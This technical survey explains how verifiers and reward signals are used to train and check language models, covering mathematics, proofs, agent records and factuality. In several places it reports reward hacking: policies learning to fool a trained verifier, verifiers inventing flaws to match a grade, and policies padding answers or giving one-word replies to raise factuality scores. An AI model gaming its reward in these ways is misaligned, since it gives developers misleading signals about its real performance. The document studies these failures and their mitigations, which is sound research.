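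| A full solution, no reference | Is this solution correct? | The probability of "Yes" | Accepts a plausible solution with a hidden mistake |
| A solution divided into steps | Is this step correct? | A label or score for each step | Lets the label of one step influence the next |
| A proof | Does every step follow? | A grade and a list of flaws | Overlooks a gap, or invents one |
| The record of an agent's actions | Did the agent complete the task? | Pass or fail | Decides from too little of the record |

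### Matching a reference answer

If the reference answer is "3 hours" and the policy writes "180 minutes", a program that compares the two strings will reject a correct answer. Better programs can parse formulas and recognise equal fractions, but someone has to write a rule for every kind of equivalence.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how much this matters. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, generated two solutions to each, and had GPT-4o label whether the final answers matched the references. Three widely used programs had precision above 99%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the answers they accepted were wrong. Their average recall was 86%, so they rejected about one right answer in seven. Recall fell to 78% on one of the harder sets and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell as the model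 writing the solutions got stronger, because problems that only strong models can solve often have answers that are hard to match by rule.

A language model can recognise that 180 minutes is three hours. Huang and colleagues tested model verifiers on the answers that one of the programs had rejected, about one in six of which were correct.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 84% | 51% |
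| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 79% | 59% |
| xVerify-3B, trained to verify | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B, trained to verify | 90% | 86% |

The best of these models recovered most of the right answers that the program had missed, but one in ten of the answers it accepted was wrong. The two kinds of verifier therefore work well in sequence, with the model checking only the answers that the program rejects. This hybrid raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%. When Huang and colleagues used it to supply the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program supplied the reward alone. Training took about a quarter longer. The gain depended on which model the hybrid used, since the policy learnt to fool one of the trained verifiers, a problem that a later section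 discusses.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model verifier matters most when the training data is hard to verify. If the answers are all whole numbers, a program may therefore be enough to check them.

Newer models still make many mistakes when given the reference answer. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) tested verifiers on a set of verdicts that people had checked. GPT-5.4-mini was right 82.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84.3% of the time. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 56.1% to 85.0% after training on the task. It also runs on an ordinary processor, whereas using GPT-5.4-mini for 250 passes over the evaluation suite would cost about $12,000.

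### Judging a solution without a reference

A reference answer is usually unavailable once a system is in use, so the verifier gets only the problem and a proposed solution. Its score is typically the probability it assigns to "Yes", as in the work of Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

Training such a verifier requires solutions marked right or wrong, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems produces these in large numbers. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, use them a second time. Their method, RL^V, trains one model as both solver and verifier by maximising

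J = J_RL + λ × J_verify.

J_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective. J_verify is the average log-probability the model gives to the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No", on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions it has just written. The weight λ sets how much verification counts.

The trained model samples many solutions to a new problem, scores each one itself and picks the final answer with the highest total score. Suppose three of five solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.6. In tests on a hard competition, the weighted vote beat both a plain vote and Best-of-N for a model that writes short solutions, once it had sampled at least eight.

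Sareen and colleagues compared RL^V with a model that was trained with the same reinforcement learning but without J_verify, then prompted to judge its own solutions. With 512 solutions per problem, RL^V's accuracy was 4% higher on MATH500 and more than 10% higher on graduate-level physics questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. The abstract reports a gain of over 20% on MATH, so the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Some of the jointly trained models were also better at solving problems in a single attempt, which suggests that learning to verify can help with solving.

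### Another solution or another check?

RL^V's verdict is a single token, so checking a solution adds little to the cost of writing it. A verifier that writes a rationale costs far more, and the same computation could pay for additional solutions and a plain vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple formula for the total cost:

C = S × (1 + λV).

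S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ now stands for the length of a check relative to a solution. In the main experiment λ was 2, because the checks the verifier learnt from tended to be longer than the solutions.

The table shows three ways to spend 128 model calls. The last column assumes that each solution has a 10% chance of being right.

| Solutions | Checks per solution | Model calls | Cost, in solutions | Chance that at least one is right |
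|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 128 | 128 | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 7 | 16 + 112 = 128 | 240 | 81% |
| 4 | 31 | 4 + 124 = 128 | 252 | 34% |

If the model generates only four solutions, the verifier probably has no correct one to find. Among 128 unchecked solutions, at least one is almost certainly correct, but a vote will miss it if the model gives the same wrong answer more often. The second row is a compromise, but a developer could use the same amount of computation to generate 240 solutions and take a vote.

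Singhi and colleagues found that voting was the better choice for most practical amounts of computation. They used Llama-3.1-8B to solve competition problems and a fine-tuned copy to check the solutions. Checking needed eight times the computation of voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times to improve on the best voting result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving beyond about 128 solutions, so additional computation was better used for checks. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. As computation increases, the researchers recommend increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

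A developer can also save expensive checks for doubtful cases. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) gives each cheap verifier two thresholds. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system accepts a response that scores 0.95, rejects one that scores 0.1, and sends one that scores 0.6 to an expensive but reliable verifier. It then uses the reliable verifier's results to adjust the thresholds.

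### Checking step by step

A verifier often misjudges a long solution because it overlooks one line. Process reward models rate every step, which makes the verifier look at each line. Most of them have been discriminative, and discriminative models need many labels. PRM800K, a well-known human-labelled dataset, contains about 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions.

A generative process reward model writes a check of each step in a solution before labelling that step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these two stages "think" and "judge". In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, ThinkPRM, with about 8,000 of PRM800K's labels. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote checks of existing solutions, and a program kept 1,000 checks whose step labels all matched the human ones. Fine-tuning on these took a few hours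 on one graphics processor. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, than discriminative scorers trained on about a hundred times as many labels.

ThinkPRM needs so few labels because the model it starts from can already reason about mathematics. The labels only select good examples of checking, whereas a discriminative scorer must learn from the labels themselves. The comparison slightly favours ThinkPRM, since its training examples also contain knowledge from a larger model, which the discriminative scorer did not have.

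The step labels still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues also collected 128,000 checks by testing only whether the final verdict was right. A verifier trained on these was much worse than one trained on 65,000 checks that labelled every step correctly. This fits the earlier finding that a right verdict is weak evidence of a sound rationale.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) labeled solution steps without human annotators. For each step, they had a model finish the solution 32 to 128 times from that point and measured how often it reached the known answer. They divided this success rate by the rate before the step and labeled the step good if the ratio was at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 50% to 45% has a ratio of 0.9 and passes, while one that lowers it to 20% has a ratio of 0.4 and fails. QwQ-32B then produced a second set of labels by writing a check of each step,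 including a short program to test the calculation, and running the program. Zhao and colleagues discarded any solution for which the two sets of labels disagreed, about 51% of the data, and trained on the remaining 23,000 examples.

| Step checker | Training examples | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, discriminative | about 344,000 | 73.5 |
| Same data as GenPRM, "Yes" or "No" only | 23,000 | 60.0 |
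| GenPRM-7B | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, discriminative | about 344,000 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, average of eight checks | 23,000 | 80.5 |

The second and third rows used the same examples, so the written check accounts for a 15-point gain. Most of that gain comes from the reasoning in words. With eight checks, leaving out the programs lowered the score only from 80.5 to 79.3.

A smaller set of labelled examples does not necessarily take less compute to produce. At 64 completions per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 640 completions, and about half of the labelled solutions are later discarded.

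Generative step checkers also make mistakes of their own. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM was more likely to mark a step as wrong if it had already marked an earlier one wrong. Reasoning models without fine-tuning often tried to solve the problem from scratch, or repeated themselves until they ran out of space and never gave a verdict. Changing a few words in their instructions could move the score by 3 to 4 points. Fine-tuning made the unfinished checks much less common.

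### Grading a proof: DeepSeekMath-V2

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to match. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only after someone has translated it into a formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, instead grades proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. It combines a verifier, a second verifier that checks the first, and a prover (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

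The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a grade. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. They then trained the verifier with GRPO, using the reward

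R_score = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

for output in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier earns the full reward for a grade of 0 even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's reports as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* to do the same. It checks whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the grade, and its score multiplies the verifier's reward:

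R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

A verifier that gives the right grade for an invented reason now gets little or no reward. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. However, those scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so scores from mathematicians would be more convincing.

The prover has to write a proof and then grade it. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Its reward for correctly formatted output is

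R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self,

where R_proof is the verifier's grade. R_self is the accuracy of the prover's own grade, calculated in the same way as R_score, times the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. The table assumes that the meta-verifier gives full marks.

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
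| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In practice the meta-verifier would probably mark down the two false claims, so the third reward would be even lower. The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. Its best strategy is therefore to look for mistakes and fix as many as it can before it finishes.

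As the prover improves, its mistakes get harder to spot and the verifier needs new examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports with the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms no report of a flaw, the proof gets 1. The system discards the remaining cases or sends them to a mathematician. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

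For the hardest problems, the finished model starts by writing 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,160 texts in total. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight analyses, and writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. It can repeat this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 analyses. If every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, a full run generates more than half a million texts for one problem.

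| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part of another |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

Experts working for DeepSeek graded these proofs, and the two olympiad results would have earned gold medals. When the model did not solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. The evidence for some other claims is weaker because DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier did the grading. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but a prover trained to satisfy that verifier has an obvious advantage over two models that were not trained to satisfy it. The same verifier graded the experiment that showed proofs improving over several rounds of revision.

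Later work has applied meta-verification outside mathematics. OmniVerifier-M1 (2026) checks generated images and must use boxes, points or lines to mark the faults it reports. A program can compare these marks with the correct positions, so part of meta-verification no longer needs a language model.

### Giving partial credit

DeepSeekMath-V2's grade of 0.5 gives the optimiser a training signal when no proof in a group is perfect. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) takes partial credit further with an image verifier designed to split a request into yes/no questions and use the share of "Yes" answers as the score. "Two red cups on a wooden table" might become four questions, about the number of cups, their colour, the table's material and the position of the cups. An image of three red cups on a wooden table would score 0.75, while a binary verifier would give it 0,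 the same score as an unrelated image.

They calculate how much a binary reward loses. Suppose a request has K questions and a share q_k of the generated images satisfies exactly k of them. Among pairs of images that differ in quality, a binary reward ranks the better one higher in a share

2 × q_K × (1 − q_K) / (1 − Σ q_k²)

of cases. With three questions and shares of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% for zero to three satisfied, this is 0.32/0.70, or about 46%. The other pairs tie. A graded reward gets all of them right, provided that it answers every question correctly, which no real verifier does.

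The graded verifier was only slightly more accurate than the binary one on a benchmark of visual checks (68.4% against 67.2%). The difference was much larger when the two verifiers supplied the reward for training the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with the graded verifier and to 0.70 with the binary one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the finer reward.

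### Checking what an agent did

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or placing orders. An agent's report that it cancelled an order doesn't prove that it did, so the verifier has to look for evidence in the record of actions and results, which may be very long.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares five systems that grade such records. The table gives their results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

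| Verifier | F1 | Accuracy | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.96 | 97% | 67 million | $298 |
| Gandalf | 0.92 | 95% | 147 million | $388 |
| Archipelago | 0.92 | 95% | 82 million | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | 0.65 | 73% | 5 million | $76 |
| AAAJ | 0.52 | 53% | 2 million | $235 |

The three accurate systems read at least 13 times as much as the other two. A verifier that reads as little of the record as those two probably misses the evidence it needs, however capable the model is. The amount read doesn't fully explain accuracy, though, because Gandalf read twice as much as Sauron and did slightly worse.

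The system mattered much more than the model. Sauron's F1 was 0.95 with Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.94 with the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini version cost $60, less than either of the weak systems in the table.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Training with a verifier often relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is clearest in problems with explicit rules, such as sudoku. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but anyone can check the finished grid by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, and a short program can do the same without being given the solution.

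A language model does not automatically share this advantage. Checking a graph colouring is just as mechanical, yet GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct colourings in experiments by Stechly and colleagues. The image verifier of Liu and colleagues also had trouble with sudoku. They trained an image generator to fill in small grids, and it scored 77.7% when trained with a verifier that saw only the puzzle and the result, and 90.0% when the verifier also saw the solved grid. For mazes, the scores were 67.8% and 85.3%. They suggest that a verifier without the solution first has to work out what the result should look like, so it can make mistakes in its reasoning as well as in the comparison.

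The same applies to many word problems. To check whether $42 is the right saving on a cable bill, the verifier more or less has to calculate the saving. This may be why checks were about twice as long as solutions in Singhi and colleagues' experiments, and why another solution usually helped more than another check. If checking were much easier than solving, we would expect a modest number of checks to justify their compute early on.

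Training can produce a useful verifier even when the original model checks answers poorly. Shao and colleagues started with a model that could not reliably judge its own proofs, and trained a verifier good enough to improve it. Zhao and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter GenPRM to criticise the solutions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After three rounds of revision, Gemma's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.9% to 55.4%, compared with 50.8% when it criticised its own solutions. A smaller model can therefore help a larger one, at least if it has specialised in checking. However, GenPRM had also learnt from the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, so its knowledge did not depend on its size alone.

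Even with a good verifier, showing that a proof is wrong is easier than showing that it is right. One confirmed flaw is enough to reject a proof, and confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Accepting a proof means trusting that the verifier has missed nothing. Repeating the analysis with the same model reduces the risk of missing a flaw by less than independent analyses would. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the model has not learned that a theorem requires a certain condition, it may overlook the missing condition all 64 times.

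## How is a text checked for factual consistency, and can the check serve as a reward?

A verifier can check a summary or a biography by comparing each claim in it with written evidence, and the result depends on which evidence the verifier uses. Most of the methods used for mathematics can't be applied to these texts, because they have no final answer to match and no proof to follow.

*Factual consistency* means agreement with a given source. If a newspaper article mistakenly says the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899, a summary that repeats the date is consistent with the article but false, while one that corrects it to 1889 is true but inconsistent. *Factuality* means truth about the world, which a checker approximates by searching an encyclopaedia or the web. Developers usually want summaries to be consistent, but a biography that a chatbot writes from memory has no given source, so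 they check its factuality instead.

Models often fail the consistency check even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites Vectara's leaderboard for summaries, where the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%.

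### From a text to a score

Most checkers follow roughly the same procedure. A text to check might be "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899 and is 330 metres tall. It was the world's tallest structure until 1930."

1. A language model splits the text into claims that each contain one piece of information. Here there are three, about the date, the height and the record. The model also has to replace "It" with "The Eiffel Tower", or the last claim makes no sense alone.
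2. The system finds evidence for each claim, either in the given source or through a search.
3. A verifier decides whether the evidence supports each claim.
4. A rule combines the decisions. The most common one takes the share of supported claims, called *factual precision*, which is 2/3 here.

Splitting a text into claims can give different results each time. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran one checker, VeriScore, twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 extracted claims by hand and agreed that 24 were not claims.

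The rule for combining the verifier's judgments of each part matters when one part of a text is wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a strict rule, which accepts a claim only if the verifier supports every part, and uses a softer one, which accepts a claim if the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores is above 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so even the softer rule would reject that claim because of its one low score.

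### From entailment classifiers to current checkers

Early checkers such as FactCC (2020), SummaC (2022) and AlignScore (2023) relied on entailment. An entailment classifier estimates whether a passage implies a sentence, without generating any text.

FActScore (2023) introduced the method of splitting a text into single facts, and used it to check biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other subjects. It also rewrites vague references and removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and dropped SAFE's relevance filter because its developers thought it discarded too many checkable claims. MiniCheck (2024) improved the step of deciding whether evidence supports a claim. It uses a small model trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims, which matched GPT-4 at this task.

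Researchers now compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%, even though it would judge 92% of the claims in the largest dataset correctly.

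Hobbs and Hinson list these averages as of 15 November 2026.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Combines three models | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not given | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Not given | 78.5% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |

The order of the top systems means little. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which includes the scores of the four systems below it, and Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it. The labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them. The table shows that even the best checkers still make many mistakes. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, all seven systems score about 60%, not far above chance.

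Splitting a text into parts makes checking more accurate on some material and less accurate on other material. GauntletScore questions its models about each part of a claim. On news articles with summaries of several sentences, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, checking each summary as a whole, caught 21. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while the same component alone accepted 88%. In a sample of these wrongly rejected claims, it often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim for which a trivial detail was missing.

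### A trained checker or a prompted model?

All the systems in the table except GauntletScore are *decision models*, which answer a closed question with a probability and generate no text. They are cheaper to run than a prompted large general-purpose model. Hobbs and Hinson compared two commercial decision models with one prompted general-purpose model on 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
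|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Prompted frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The two models have similar overall scores but make different errors. Suppose a company checks 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported. At these rates, model A would flag about 163 claims, of which 68 would be real errors. The frontier model would flag about 263, of which 80 would be real errors. With the frontier model, a reviewer would have to read 100 more flagged claims to find 12 more errors, which may be worthwhile for a medical summary but not for a news digest.

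A small model usually needs training before it can compete with stronger models. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.9 on the Wikipedia claims, while o3-mini scored 88.9. Another option is to combine small models, as RAIM does. Hobbs and Hinson report that this system merges the verdicts of ten models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and came within about 2.9 points of a frontier model at 1/64 of the price.

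Small checkers can also write a rationale, as *ThinknCheck* (2026) does with a model of 1 billion parameters. Checking claims about the world also depends on the search for evidence. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter model plan web searches, summarise the results and search again if necessary. The system reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, and beat earlier systems built on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

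### What the score rewards

A metric can be adequate for comparing finished texts and still give a policy the wrong incentive. If an answer makes ten claims and the checker supports eight, the answer's precision is 0.8. If the policy then keeps only two of the supported claims, precision rises to 1.0, but the reader loses the other six.

SAFE's developers addressed this with F1@K, which also counts how much the answer contains. With S supported claims out of T, and a target of K supported claims,

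precision = S/T, recall = min(1, S/K), and F1@K is their harmonic mean.

The table uses a target of ten.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Two safe claims | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Two safe claims and eight true ones about something else | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

F1@K removes the advantage of the short answer, but the padded answer now gets a perfect score. The metric counts true claims even if they are irrelevant to the question, unless the checker filters them out.

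The target K is also somewhat arbitrary. With K = 20, the full answer's score falls from 0.80 to 0.53. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so adding another model to the comparison can change every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that this changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

### Using the check as a reward

Roit and colleagues (2023) trained a summariser with an entailment classifier as the reward, and reported that its summaries became more concise and more faithful to their articles. A reward that favours saying less does limited harm here, because a summary is supposed to be short. It is a bigger problem for open-ended questions, where a good answer may need dozens of facts.

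Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering such questions, using a variant of GRPO. They needed a faster checker first. VeriScore took about two minutes per response, and running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds. Their reward is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0),

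and a response in the wrong format gets −1. The terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
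| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

One likely reason the precision-only policy did not learn to give two-claim answers is the 1 in the denominator, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, the full answer in the example above scores 8/11 = 0.73 and the two-claim answer only 2/3 = 0.67. The policy added general statements instead. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The second trained policy has the best precision and far more supported claims than the original model, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers least often.

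The relevance term fixed most of this, but its weight is small. Adding eight true but off-topic claims to the full answer would raise the precision term from 8/11 to 16/19, a gain of 0.115, which is slightly more than the 0.1 that depends on relevance.

DPO training on pairs of responses that differed in precision gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because the DPO pairs were chosen without considering relevance.

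### No reward for an answer with an error

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a cruder signal called binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). A language model compares the whole response with retrieved documents. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. This skips the splitting step and is two to four times faster than the VeriScore reward.

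In principle, this reward favours short answers even more than precision does. Suppose each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right. Expected precision is 0.9 at any length, but the chance that every claim is right is 81% with two claims and 35% with ten. An answer with no claims always passes. The KL penalty counters this incentive. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative responses.

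Training Qwen3-8B with a suitable penalty reduced the share of wrong claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges how well responses follow instructions, fell from 54.7% to 53.9%.

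When the same model was trained on VeriScore, a similar share of its claims were wrong (40.6%), but its AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2%. Its answers were vaguer and contained more trivially true general statements. A third policy, trained on a general judge's quality rating from 0 to 10, made slightly more false claims than before training. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected the factual error in one example response, this judge's rating rose by only 0.1.

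### How much should "I don't know" earn?

A model that lacks the answer to a short factual question can decline to answer. Whether it learns to do so depends on the reward for abstaining.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so it should answer when *p* is above 50%. More generally, if the reward for abstaining is *a*, it should answer when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2.

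| Reward scheme | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | When answering earns more than abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +1 | −1 | −1 | Always, if there is any chance of being right |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 | When p is above 50% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. Training with the accuracy-only reward raised its correct answers to 60.3%, but it almost stopped abstaining and still answered 39.5% incorrectly. With the TruthRL reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 24.0%. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL-trained model abstained 84.5% of the time.

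Without retrieved documents, the models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. Llama's average accuracy over four test sets fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. The abstention did not extend to mathematics, and Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A model trained with supervised learning to say "I don't know" refused to answer 91.3% of the same problems.

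The best reward for abstaining depends on how much a developer values an honest refusal. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on CRAG, and the policy abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, respectively. They prefer 0, which gave the highest score for accuracy minus errors (37.2, against 34.7 for a reward of 0.5). But that score also counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention counted as half a point, the policy trained with 0.5 would score higher, at about 52 against 49.

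Under binary RAR, abstaining is never worse than answering, so only the KL penalty preserves the policy's answers. The penalty worked fairly well on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. The policy abstained on 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 40.2%, up from 22.3%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the policy to guess every time, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% for the original model, so it had not forgotten the answers.

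*KARL* (2026) identifies a problem with fixed rewards early in training. Suppose a GRPO group has three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under TruthRL's scheme the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. Lowering the abstention's reward to −0.5 does not help, because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of the rewards, and both shrink in proportion. If most groups contain no correct answer, the policy may learn to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer.

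*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, using the sampled responses to estimate how confident the policy is. It preserved accuracy but beat the fixed scheme on only 17 of 31 datasets, so its advantage is not very consistent.

### An independent test

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods for improving factuality and did not fully reproduce the published results of any. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same questions. Almost no score was significantly better than the original model's. One exception came from FAITH, a method whose reward suits short answers. Training with it had led the model to answer requests for biographies with about one word, and such replies are sometimes precise.

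The other exception was the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017 once irrelevant claims were left out. This is far below the published gain, but the new run used only about a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence of what the full method can do. Binary RAR and TruthRL were not among the five.

Amatya and colleagues also looked for claims that were supported but did not address the question. They found such claims in 36% of the biographies from the Chen, Kulikov method, and the method's reward rose with the number of these claims, which they call reward hacking. However, the rates for methods that wrote long answers ranged from 36% to 46%, so the reward may not have caused the irrelevant claims.

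On hand-labelled claims where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on these verdicts would therefore lose reward for many supported claims.

### RLAC: checking only the likeliest error

An eight-sentence biography may contain more than 30 facts, and a training run produces thousands of biographies. Checking every fact takes a lot of work, and most checks only confirm what is true. *RLAC*, short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead has a critic choose the one fact to check.

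1. The policy, which they call the generator, writes several biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and names a fact that is probably wrong, such as "The tower was completed in 1899" in the Eiffel Tower example.
3. An external validator checks only that fact. Here the validator is FActScore, which uses Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is right, or does not appear in the text, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
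5. DPO makes the winning outputs of both models more likely, and the cycle repeats.

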